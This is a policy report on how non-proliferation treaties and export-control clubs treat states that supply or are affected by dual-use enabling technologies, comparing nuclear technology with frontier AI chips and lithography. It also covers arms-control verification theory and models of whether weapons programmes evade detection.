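# Governing dual-use enabling technologies: the role of states that do not possess the most dangerous capabilities

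## How non-proliferation rules divide states, and whom they leave out

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. A nuclear reactor produces electricity, but its spent fuel contains plutonium, which can be used in weapons. A rocket that puts a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead. An enabling technology is a component, material, tool or body of knowledge that makes a dangerous capability possible, cheaper or more effective. Centrifuges that enrich uranium enable nuclear weapons, and specialised chips enable artificial intelligence (AI). Governments that want to keep the most dangerous capabilities from spreading regulate both the capabilities and the trade in what goes into them.

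Non-proliferation rules take two forms, treaties and export-control clubs. The treaties are legally binding, and the most important of them, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), divides states into the few that have the weapon and the rest, which promise never to get it. Not every arms treaty divides states this way. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention forbids chemical weapons to all its parties. Export-control clubs are informal groups of supplier governments that agree on which goods to license or refuse, and they divide states by what they sell. The NPT gives no separate standing to a country that makes a vital part for someone else's weapon, or to one that would be among the victims if the weapon went off. The clubs give the victims no standing either.

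### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. The full text is in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, from the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA). The other articles depend on the definition in Article IX of a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states meet that test: the United States, Russia as heir to the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

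A state's class under the treaty depends on when it first tested a nuclear device, not on whether it has nuclear weapons now. India first tested one in 1974, so it could join today only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its arsenal. Moving the cutoff date would take an amendment. Under Article VIII, that needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects civilian nuclear sites. *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (Squassoni, 2021) counts nine countries with nuclear weapons. Because the treaty classes only five of them as nuclear-weapon states, this report uses "possessor state" below to mean any of the nine.

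Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty set out its central promises. Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them, or to seek help in making them.

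Article III concerns safeguards, which are the declarations, measurements and inspections that the IAEA uses to check that no one diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. Only non-nuclear-weapon states have to accept them, and they must do so for all the nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. The article's second paragraph, the only part of the NPT that regulates states as sellers, applies to every party, including the five nuclear-weapon states. Each party promises not to provide nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce weapons-usable material, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material.

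The rule covers only nuclear material and purpose-built nuclear equipment, and only when the buyer is a non-nuclear-weapon state. If a Dutch or Japanese firm sells guidance electronics, sensors or software that ends up in the arsenal of one of the five nuclear-weapon states, no article of the NPT covers the sale.

Non-nuclear-weapon states receive two promises in return for restraint. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits those in a position to help to share equipment, materials and know-how, with particular regard to developing countries. In Article VI, each party undertakes to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. These disarmament commitments are less precise than the safeguards obligations of non-nuclear-weapon states, which had 18 months from the start of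 negotiations to bring their safeguards agreements into force and whose activities inspectors can check. Article VI sets no deadline and provides for no inspections. Whether the exchange still holds is contested.

Two further articles give states without nuclear weapons some freedom of action. Article VII preserves the right of any group of states to sign a regional treaty keeping nuclear weapons out of their territories, as Latin American governments had already agreed to do in 1967. Article X lets any party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that in November 2026 MPs in Tehran were debating whether to leave.

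Nearly all states belong to the NPT. The IAEA counts 191 parties, while the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* gives 190, or 191 with North Korea, whose legal status the parties have never settled. India, Israel and Pakistan refused to sign because they consider the treaty discriminatory, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The parties meet roughly every five years to review the treaty, and by custom they adopt a final document only by consensus. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that they failed to adopt one at the last three conferences, in 2015, 2022 and May 2026.

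### The export-control clubs

Four clubs fill in what the treaties leave open about trade. None of them is a treaty, and all four decide by consensus.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, has 48 participating governments. According to its guide, it keeps two lists. The Trigger List covers goods made for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants, whose sale "triggers" a requirement for IAEA safeguards in the buyer's country. The Dual-Use List covers goods with ordinary industrial uses that could also contribute substantially to a weapons programme, such as certain machine tools and high-strength steels.

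The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987, and it has 35 partners. According to the MTCR, its main concern is rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres. Partners almost always refuse to export complete systems of that kind and never export factories for them. They decide case by case whether to export smaller systems and dual-use parts.

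The Australia Group controls precursor chemicals, pathogens, toxins, and equipment, such as reaction vessels and fermenters, that can be used to make chemical and biological weapons. It first met in 1985, after Iraq had made chemical weapons with materials bought from ordinary commercial firms. Its participants are 42 states and the European Union, and do not include Russia or China.

The Wassenaar Arrangement dates from 1996 and has the widest scope, covering conventional arms and a long list of dual-use goods, including machine tools, electronics and computers. Although it succeeded the committee through which Western governments had embargoed the Soviet bloc, its 42 participating states include Russia but not China.

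The clubs all work in much the same way. Participants agree on a list of controlled items and on guidelines, and each government writes them into its own law. A firm that wants to export a listed item applies to its own government for a licence, and the club itself neither approves nor refuses the sale. In the NSG and the MTCR, a government that refuses a licence tells the others, and they consult it before approving a sale of the same item to the same customer. Otherwise, a refusal would only move the order to a competitor. Most of the clubs also expect participants to control unlisted goods when they have reason to think the buyer wants them for a weapon.

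Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) face no penalty for departing from its rules. In 2011 the United States led the NSG to tighten its conditions for selling technology to enrich uranium or to extract plutonium from spent fuel. In July 2026 it signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that could permit Saudi enrichment up to 20 percent, and did not require Saudi Arabia to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?* (2026), which is sharply critical of the deal, argues that the United States risks weakening the credibility of rules it had championed. The NSG can also waive its own rules by consensus. In 2008 it exempted India from its usual safeguards condition, although some participants were reluctant, as the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*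 notes.

Some states without nuclear weapons help write the rules while others are left out, a difference that a division into "haves" and "have-nots" hides. Of the 48 governments in the NSG, 43 have no nuclear weapons; of the 35 in the MTCR, 30 have none. Such states have helped write the rules of nuclear trade for half a century, each with a veto, because they are exporters. States that export little are mostly absent. South Africa is the only African state in any of the four clubs, and no Pacific island state belongs to one. The MTCR expanded from 7 to 35 partners, but SIPRI (2022), the Stockholm peace research institute, found that growth had largely stalled since the early 2000s, with the partners deadlocked over new admissions.

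The Nuclear Suppliers Group rejects the charge of discrimination, pointing out that its guidelines apply to participants and non-participants alike, that most participants are big importers, and that almost all refusals have concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. This is a fair reply to a complaint about unequal treatment, but it does not address the fact that more than 140 parties to the NPT buy on conditions they had no part in setting.

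### How frontier AI depends on chips and the machines that make them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer trains such a model by running enormous quantities of text, images and code through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. Each calculation is simple, but there are so many that training occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, in data centres, for weeks or months. Running the finished model for users takes still more chips. This processing power is usually called compute.

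Few companies can supply the computing hardware for advanced AI. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. To make a chip, TSMC coats a disc of silicon with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a circuit pattern onto it, etches the pattern into the surface and repeats the cycle for dozens of layers. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints with light of a very short wavelength. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that do this, and it depends on mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. Japanese firms make much of the light-sensitive chemical and many of the machines that apply it, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory that sits next to the processor.

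A stage of a supply chain with so few producers is a chokepoint, because withholding its product stops or delays everyone downstream. Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium in this respect. Both are very hard to make, and because they are physical goods, a government can count them and refuse to ship them. A trained model is a computer file, so anyone who obtains it can copy it, and running it takes far less compute than training it did.

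Existing non-proliferation rules are poorly suited to the AI chip supply chain. Wassenaar's dual-use list includes some chips and chipmaking equipment, but Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state, belongs to none of the four multilateral export control regimes. No treaty classifies states by whether they have frontier AI.

### NC3, counterforce and strategic stability

The subjects of AI and nuclear weapons overlap in the systems that control nuclear forces, known as nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 consists of the satellites and radars that warn of an attack, the command posts where leaders make decisions, and the links that carry their orders to missile crews, submarines and bombers. A false warning might lead to a launch that nobody had reason to order, and a broken link might convince a government that it has to fire before it loses the ability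 to.

Counterforce means attacking an adversary's weapons, above all its nuclear forces, before they can be used. This requires finding them. Missile silos are fixed, but mobile launchers and submarines are safe only as long as nobody can track them, so better sensors and faster analysis of their data may matter as much as more warheads.

Strategic stability is a condition in which no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up its nuclear force. Counterforce can undermine it, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a country has 100 mobile missiles and its rival could expect to destroy 60 of them in a surprise attack. With 40 missiles left, retaliation is close to certain, so neither side gains by striking first. Now suppose the rival adds no warheads but improves its tracking enough to expect to destroy 98. Its missile defences might stop the last two. The country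 with the 100 missiles then has reason to launch early in a crisis, before it loses them, and to build many more in peacetime.

States without nuclear weapons have begun to raise concerns about emerging technologies with the states that have them. The United States, Russia and China have already built elements of these technologies into their forces, including AI-enhanced nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and hypersonic missiles, according to Schiff and Ashtakala (2026), in *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore*. At the 2025 preparatory meeting for the NPT review conference, Thailand warned of "catastrophic escalation" from AI in nuclear command, Brazil argued that it raises the chance of nuclear use, and Kazakhstan spoke of miscalculation and misuse. Schiff and Ashtakala think the debate dwells too much on such dangers and neglects how the same tools could help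 inspectors. Little came of either concern. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) records that the 2026 conference failed to address the link between AI and nuclear weapons.

### Possessor, supplier and affected states

A possessor state has the most dangerous capability in question, such as nuclear weapons, or has jurisdiction over the developers of frontier AI. Any other state is a non-possessor. A supplier state has firms or laboratories that make an enabling technology others need. An affected state would be harmed if the capability were used, or is disadvantaged by controls on it, for instance because it cannot buy the reactors or chips it wants.

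These are roles, and one country can hold several at once. It can also hold different ones for different technologies.

| State | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Possessor; supplier of reactors, fuel and equipment; affected, as a target | Possessor; supplier of chip designs and chipmaking tools; affected |
| Netherlands | Supplier of uranium enrichment; affected | Supplier of lithography machines; affected |
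| Japan | Supplier of reactor components; affected, as the only country to suffer nuclear attack | Supplier of chipmaking machines and chemicals; affected |
| Kazakhstan | Supplier, as the largest producer of mined uranium; affected by Soviet tests on its soil | Affected; depends on imported chips |
| Marshall Islands | Affected by 67 US tests between 1946 and 1958 | Affected; depends on imported chips |

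Under the NPT, four of these five countries are in the same class and have the same duties. Membership in the four clubs divides them further. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan belong to all four, Kazakhstan only to the NSG, and the Marshall Islands to none.

Some states do not fit neatly into one role. Kazakhstan had Soviet warheads on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up, and sent them to Russia. The Netherlands has no nuclear weapons of its own, but according to former prime minister Ruud Lubbers, US nuclear bombs are stored under American custody at a Dutch air base. A country can also become a supplier against its will. In the 1970s, according to Squassoni's collection, a scientist working for Pakistan's weapons programme stole enrichment know-how from a civilian project in the Netherlands. The broadest role is that of "affected" state, since a large nuclear war would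 harm everybody. Calling a state affected is therefore not very informative without some measure of how severe the harm would be and how likely it is.

The case for listening to the Netherlands differs from the case for listening to the Marshall Islands. The Dutch government can withhold a machine that nobody else makes, so rules on advanced chips may fail without its cooperation. The Marshall Islands has no such leverage, and its claim rests on the harm it has suffered and could suffer again. A country might have a strong claim of one kind and none of the other, and an institution that suits suppliers, such as a small club that works by consensus, may serve those exposed to harm poorly. This leaves open which non-possessor states should accept binding rules, which should have a say in making them, and through what institution.

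## What counts as an enabling technology

Whether a country counts as a supplier state depends on how strict the definition of an enabling technology is. Under a loose definition, every steel exporter is a supplier. Under a very strict one, which covers only what is essential to building a weapon, even makers of uranium centrifuges don't count, because a bomb can use plutonium instead.

### Weapons, delivery systems, dual-use goods and latent capability

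*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) defines a weapon as an object for inflicting injury or damage on enemy personnel or equipment. A centrifuge part is not a weapon, however much it contributes to a bomb, because it does not do the damage itself. A delivery system, such as a missile or a bomber, carries the weapon to its target. The weapon and delivery system together make up the dangerous capability, and the guidance unit that steers the missile is an enabling technology.

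A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses, and enabling if it contributes to a particular capability. Lorries are dual-use, but they do not bring any state noticeably closer to a nuclear weapon. Equipment for assembling warheads is enabling even though it has no civilian use.

A state has a latent capability when its factories, materials and staff would let it build a weapon at short notice. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) count roughly ten technologically advanced members of the NPT that know the complete nuclear fuel cycle and have not built a weapon. Such a state's latent capability consists of the enabling technologies it has accumulated and the people who can use them.

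Some writers use the term more broadly. *Double or Nothing?* (Montgomery 2020) treats enabling technologies as another name for general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, semiconductors and the internet, which speed up innovation in many sectors. A centrifuge part would not qualify because it does one job in one industry. For deciding who is a supplier, it is more useful to define an enabling technology by the specific capability it enables. For example, a very precise guidance unit adds little to a missile's ability to threaten a city, which is a large target, but a great deal to its ability to destroy a hardened silo in a counterforce strike.

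### Four tests and seven examples

Four tests help show how strongly a technology enables a capability and whether anyone can control it. Necessity concerns whether a state could get the capability without technology of that kind. Substitution concerns how soon, and at what cost, a buyer refused by one supplier could find another source or make do with something else. Effort is the share of the remaining work that the technology removes. Denial concerns whether its holders can refuse it to a particular buyer and enforce that refusal.

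Effort is the hardest to judge, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Montgomery gives the example of China, which had planned to use plutonium in its first bomb and switched to enriched uranium after receiving Soviet help. According to an analysis he cites, China could have tested a plutonium bomb of its own at around the same time. Soviet assistance was large but may have saved China very little time.

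| Example | Capability | Necessary? | Substitutes | Effort removed | Can holders deny it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge parts | Nuclear weapons | No, plutonium is another route | Domestic production, after years of work | Varies with the buyer's skills | Partly |
| Missile guidance units | Counterforce missiles | Yes | Less precise civilian sensors | Large | Partly |
| DNA synthesis machines | Biological weapons | No, past programmes did without | Commercial DNA suppliers | One step among many | Poorly |
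| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | Frontier AI, through chips | For the finest chips | Older machines, at higher cost | Very large | Yes |
| AI chips | Frontier AI | Yes | Older chips in larger numbers, rented compute | Large | Mostly, despite smuggling |
| Open-weight models | Nuclear or biological weapons | No | Closed models, textbooks, experts | Disputed | Only before release |
| Trained specialists | All of the above | Yes | Few, and slow to train | Large | With difficulty |

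A sensitive transfer does not necessarily save the buyer effort. A.Q. Khan, the scientist who took enrichment know-how from the Netherlands to Pakistan, later ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that the network slowed proliferation. The stolen plans were incomplete, and their owner had already abandoned the design. Khan himself said that the Iranians and Libyans lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and know-how. Because all the customers needed the same parts, their orders could also be traced. American and British intelligence infiltrated the network, and in 2003 they had a shipment to Libya intercepted after tracking its parts from the factory.

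Montgomery also cites an estimate that Pakistan's centrifuge took six years to develop, compared with an average of two years in countries that developed simpler machines on their own. That comparison probably makes his case look stronger than it is, because he also says Pakistan had a weak industrial base, which might have slowed work on any design. North Korea, which shifted to domestic production, did better than Iran or Libya. The technology no doubt enlarged its stockpile, although its first test in 2006 used plutonium. Centrifuge parts are enabling, but they help far more when the buyer could almost have managed without them.

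Lithography machines pass the denial test more easily than anything else in the table. They are huge and need engineers from ASML, their only maker, to keep them running. But they are two steps away from frontier AI. Withholding a machine today reduces the supply of chips some years from now and does not affect chips already sold. Withholding chips works faster, though chips are small and numerous enough to smuggle.

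An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set in training, so that anyone can download and run it. No one can withdraw it after publication. Trained specialists are also difficult to control, because they carry tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down, and they can change employers or countries. A government can vet them and forbid certain work abroad, but it cannot physically secure their knowledge as it can equipment.

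### Does a physics degree count?

If trained specialists count as an enabling technology, then perhaps the universities that taught them do too, followed by schools and the power stations that supply them. A definition that broad would make every state a supplier and provide a pretext for restricting ordinary education and trade.

The effort test keeps the term "enabling technology" from being applied too broadly. Physicists and electricity both pass the necessity test, because no country has built a nuclear weapon without them. The denial test cannot settle what is enabling either, because a published model fails it and might still greatly help a weapons programme. The effort test considers how much work something saves. Nearly every state that might want a nuclear weapon already has physics graduates, and one more leaves almost all of the work still to do, but an engineer who has run an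 enrichment plant might save such a state years of work.

Whether something counts as an enabling technology is a matter of degree and depends on the buyer. Educating a generation of students abroad could matter a good deal to a country with hardly any scientists. Even so, under the effort test, anyone who wants to restrict something must show how much work it would save a particular kind of buyer. Substitution and denial are relevant to a separate question, which is whether a restriction would achieve anything.

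### Control lists, thresholds and catch-all clauses

Customs officers cannot apply tests like these to each shipment, so governments write control lists that name items and describe them in technical terms. The Wassenaar Arrangement's published criteria for choosing dual-use items (2018) resemble the tests above. An item should be a "major or key" element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. Governments also consider whether they can control its export effectively and specify it clearly and objectively, and whether buyers can get it outside the participating states. The Arrangement's list of more sensitive items leaves out "general commercially applied materials or components", and so omits much of what the effort test would exclude.

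Many entries on export control lists contain a performance threshold, a figure for speed, precision or power above which the exporter needs a licence. This lets a government control the best machine tools without licensing every lathe. But ordinary products improve and can eventually pass the threshold. Suppose officials set it at ten times the performance of a normal commercial machine. Normal machines would pass it in less than seven years if performance doubled every two years, and in less than two years if performance doubled every seven months.

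Officials can raise the threshold, but then they give up control of everything below the new one. Building an old weapon does not require more advanced technology as commercial products improve. A modern phone has more computing power than the computers designers used to develop the warheads of the 1960s. Montgomery lists controls on high-performance computing and encryption among the failed attempts to limit the spread of civilian technology.

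Sellers can also design products to fall just below a control threshold. In October 2022 the US government restricted AI chips based partly on how fast they exchange data with one another. Nvidia then produced a version for China with slower connections but similar computing power, and the government revised the rule a year later. Multilateral export control groups respond more slowly than single governments. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* include amendments from December 2025, but any participant, including Russia, can block a change.

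Catch-all clauses cover goods that are not on any control list. The version that the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted in 2003 requires an exporter to get permission before sending an unlisted dual-use item to a country under an arms embargo, if the authorities warn that the item may be for military use. An exporter who already knows of such a use must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. Each government defines "military end-use" for itself. To help firms notice suspicious orders, the Arrangement publishes 35 questions, such as whether the customer has turned down routine training or wants a product far more capable than the stated purpose requires.

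A catch-all clause contains no number, so it does not become outdated as a threshold does, but it depends on somebody knowing what the buyer intends. Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, identifies three assumptions behind international export controls: that governments can know whom to direct them against, can control the transfer of technology, and can define the items. Open-weight models put all three in doubt. The developer does not know who will download the model, no shipment crosses a border, and a model that helps students with chemistry may be hard to define separately from one that helps with weapons. Allison and Herzog want Wassenaar to cover open-weight models that someone could adapt for proliferation. Such a rule would have to apply before publication to have any effect.

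### Vaynman and Volpe's theory of agreements

A supplier can refuse a sale on its own, but when rivals agree to limit a technology, each also needs a way to check that the other is complying. Vaynman (2021) points out in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that the information inspectors gather to verify an agreement can also reveal a country's military vulnerabilities. Vaynman and Volpe build their theory on this trade-off. An agreement has to provide enough information to detect cheating without exposing so many secrets that the inspected state would be safer with no agreement.

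They argue that two properties of a technology determine whether both conditions can hold. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, how far military and civilian versions share a path of development, where and how states deploy them, and how quickly one can become the other. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to see more. Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in the civilian economy and in military organisations. When integration is high, inspectors see much more than they came to check. An inspector checking that a civilian factory makes no armed drones would also learn how the country might build military drones in wartime, and perhaps some trade secrets.

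| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Few obstacles to agreement (2 cases, such as long-range rockets after 1970) | Checks must protect secrets (16 cases, such as warships and aircraft) |
| Hard to distinguish | Intrusive inspection is necessary but tolerable (6 cases, such as nuclear technology) | A "dead zone" with little room for any agreement (5 cases, such as drones and cyber weapons) |

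Vaynman and Volpe needed a list of all modern armament technologies to test the theory. No accepted list existed, so they made one that included every technology states have armed themselves with as a distinct weapon or weapon platform. They then checked it against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 and against histories of failed negotiations. The final list had 24 technologies, which they divided into 29 cases because some changed character over time. For each case, they used a written codebook to rate both properties as high or low, and studied what agreements states had reached or failed to reach, what monitoring those agreements contained, and what had worried negotiators.

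The historical record broadly fits this argument. States reached almost no agreements on technologies in the dead zone, which are widely used and whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart. The one exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, had serious verification problems. When technologies were widely used but easy to distinguish, states often reached agreements, and they either relied on their own intelligence services or restricted where and when inspectors could go. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections because a battleship under construction is easy to tell from a merchant ship.

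The best evidence comes from technologies that changed category. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles, with inspections of missile and space-launch sites because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and facilities for both. The Soviet government refused. By the early 1970s military missiles sat in underground silos while space rockets still stood on open pads, and the United States dropped its demand for inspections in that decade's arms talks. Better spy satellites could also explain the change, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 US intelligence estimate that attributed it to visible differences between the rockets themselves.

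Space technology became harder to govern as its uses grew. In 1967, when satellites were few and had narrow purposes, states banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for verification. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one, and both armed forces and businesses depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban and that the information revealed by inspections could create an unacceptable risk.

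Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish, since the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. Yet non-nuclear-weapon states accepted thorough inspections under the NPT. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to nuclear technology's low integration with other technologies, so an inspector in an enrichment plant learns little about tanks or aircraft. West German officials complained in 1967 that Soviet inspectors might steal industrial secrets, but they were worried only about nuclear secrets.

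These findings have limits. Vaynman and Volpe rated the technologies knowing how the negotiations had turned out, and using a codebook reduces that problem but doesn't remove it. Only two cases, rockets and satellites, fall in the most favourable category, and both technologies also appear in another category, so the clearest evidence rests on very few technologies. Several cases neither support nor contradict the theory, including hypersonic vehicles, where other factors made arms control unattractive. Vaynman and Volpe also say that technology is one influence among many, alongside the balance of power and domestic politics.

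Most importantly for supplier states, the data set leaves out most enabling technologies. Vaynman and Volpe exclude components such as microprocessors, technologies that only enhance a weapon, support functions such as communications, and means of production. They expect most of these to be hard to distinguish and highly integrated, but note that states have had little reason to negotiate over them. Excluding means of production fits poorly with their nuclear case, which concerns the capacity to produce weapons material. Applying the theory to components therefore extends it beyond its evidence.

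Subject to that caution, centrifuge parts belong with nuclear technology, where civilian and military uses are hard to distinguish but the technology is niche. Missile guidance units are probably in the dead zone, because similar sensors steer airliners and many kinds of weapon, even though a complete long-range missile is easy to recognise. Rivals may find it easier to count missiles than to monitor their components. DNA synthesis machines are in the dead zone, like modern biotechnology in general. So are AI chips, which look the same whether they run a shopping site or a targeting system.

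Lithography machines are harder to classify. They do one job in a small number of factories, which makes them niche and easy to count, but the chips they print are used everywhere, and nothing on a chip shows its eventual use. Trained specialists are widely employed, and their intentions cannot be observed. Open-weight models are as hard to distinguish as any other AI, and Vaynman and Volpe expect AI as a whole to fall in the dead zone. However, inspecting the published weights would reveal no secrets, because the secrets are in how a state has adapted the model and what it has connected it to.

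In *The GPT Dilemma*, written at the AI company OpenAI, Hickey (2024) applies the theory to large general-purpose models and argues that distinguishability varies over a model's development. He separates the inputs (data, algorithms and compute), the trained model's capabilities, the systems that people build around it, and its deployment. Among the inputs, he considers compute the most promising place to tell uses apart. Even so, computers running a climate model could equally run a military simulation. An inspector might establish how much compute a state has without learning what it is for, and some treaty proposals accept that limit.

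The dead zone concerns agreements that need verification, which are only one form of control. Under the theory, AI chips and lithography machines are poor candidates for such agreements, but they do comparatively well on the denial test because a supplier can refuse to ship them without inspecting anyone. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of possession. They acknowledge that others can then respond only after the damage is done.

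### Technologies that hide and technologies that detect

Distinguishability also depends on how well observers can detect what others are doing, and technology changes that too. Allison and Herzog divide the technologies relevant to nuclear proliferation into two classes. Proliferation-enabling technologies make it easier to build a weapon or conceal the work. They include 3D printing, design software and AI that can stand in for scarce experts. Detection-enhancing technologies, such as heat-sensing satellites and software that finds suspicious patterns in trade records, make secret work easier to discover.

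AI belongs to both classes. A language model might guide inexperienced staff through difficult engineering, and machine learning already helps the organisation that monitors nuclear tests to tell explosions from earthquakes. 3D printing also belongs to both, since inspectors could use it to make custom monitoring tools in the field, as the Stimson Center, an American think tank, notes. Allison and Herzog do not expect the two uses to cancel each other out. Companies improve general-purpose AI continuously because customers pay for it, while governments have tended to upgrade detection in bursts after a crisis, as they did after discovering Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

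The model expresses the contest as an index, RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t), where P is the ability to evade detection and D is the ability to detect. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so detection leads by 30 points. P then rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, while D rises in steps. The probability of detecting a secret weapons programme is 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI)). This is nearly 100 percent at the start, 55 percent when the two sides are level, and barely above 10 percent once evasion leads by 15 points. The basic version of the model assumes that states begin secret programmes at a rate of one every 20 years.

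If enabling technologies double in capability every 36 months, the model gives a 16 percent chance of at least one undetected attempt to acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. The chance rises to 23 percent with a doubling time of 25 months, and to 33 percent with seven months, the pace of some AI capabilities in 2025. Three large, early improvements in detection reduce the chance to less than 1 percent in the slowest case and 12 percent in the middle case, but only to 32 percent in the fastest. If more states make attempts once evasion is far ahead of detection, the chance in the fastest case reaches 76 percent, or 59 percent with the improvements. Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can cope with moderate progress, while very fast progress would call for limiting the enabling technologies themselves or reducing states' desire for nuclear weapons.

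There is almost no risk until evasion catches up with detection. After that, the expected number of undetected attempts grows by about 0.045 a year, which is 0.05 attempts a year multiplied by a 90 percent chance of escaping notice. In the fastest case, evasion catches up after about 13 months. Over the remaining 8.9 years, the expected number of undetected attempts is 0.40, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.40), or 33 percent.

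The result depends almost entirely on when the lines cross, and the assumptions largely fix that date. Detection never rises above 82, even with the large improvements, while evasion can reach 120, so evasion must overtake detection if it grows fast enough. Faster AI also raises only P. The steps in detection are the same size in every AI scenario, although AI-enhanced monitoring is one of the improvements Allison and Herzog have in mind. They offer the index as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast. It shows what would follow if inspectors were slow to adopt AI, not whether they will be.

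Montgomery expects the net effect of AI to be small. He argues that past advances also prompted countermeasures, and that the main bottleneck has been tacit knowledge and competent organisations, which a blueprint does not provide. He is also cautious about using AI for detection, citing a 2021 pilot study in which machine learning failed to identify known proliferation risks in news articles, though AI has improved enormously since then. Allison and Herzog reply that AI differs from centrifuges because many states already have people who use it, and because it may pass on the skills that Khan's customers lacked.

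The disagreement is therefore about whether AI can supply what trained specialists know. If it can, a shortage of specialists will constrain weapons programmes less, and physical inputs will matter relatively more. Allison and Herzog cap their curve because materials and physics limit what design help can achieve. A state with excellent AI but no centrifuges, for example, would still have to build them, buy them or take the plutonium route.

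## How states without nuclear weapons can change the risk of nuclear war

A state can keep every promise it made under the NPT and still own weapons that affect whether another state uses its nuclear arsenal. The most important are long-range precision-strike weapons. These are missiles and drones with ordinary explosive warheads that can hit a particular building, aircraft or vehicle hundreds of kilometres away. The case for bringing their owners into talks about nuclear risk runs as follows:

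1. Non-nuclear weapons can threaten nuclear forces, or the radars and command posts that those forces depend on.
2. Some states without nuclear weapons now have such weapons.
3. Those states can decide to use them without a nuclear-armed ally's permission.
4. Rules agreed only among nuclear-armed states therefore leave out governments that could start an escalation to nuclear war.

The argument also depends on an often unstated assumption that a nuclear-armed state might answer a conventional strike with nuclear weapons. This assumption is the hardest part of the argument to test.

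### Conventional threats to nuclear forces

Conventional missiles can weaken a nuclear force without breaking open its silos. They can damage bombers on airfields, mobile launchers with little armour, and large early-warning radars that cannot move. In *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability*, Galileo argues that precision missiles, better surveillance, submarine detection and missile defence are together eroding confidence in second-strike forces, the weapons a state expects to have left for retaliation after an attack. The Toda Peace Institute likewise argues that the main danger of emerging technologies is that they make nuclear forces, command systems and early warning easier to attack.

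AI mainly helps an attacker find targets. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe software that sifts sensor data, recognises targets and steers drones through contested areas. They add that AI could strengthen cyber operations against nuclear command systems before a launch. Chinese and American experts both worry that nuclear forces could become easier to find. Researchers at Tsinghua University wrote in 2018 that China and Russia increasingly feared that US tracking of mobile launchers would one day threaten their ability to retaliate. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that AI and advanced sensors could expose US missile submarines, and proposed adding missiles that move by road.

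Both warnings are about what the technology might do later. Accuracy is of little use to an attacker who does not know where the target is. At the start of the 2003 Iraq war, American bombs and cruise missiles meant for Saddam Hussein more than once hit exactly where planners had aimed them, but he was not there.

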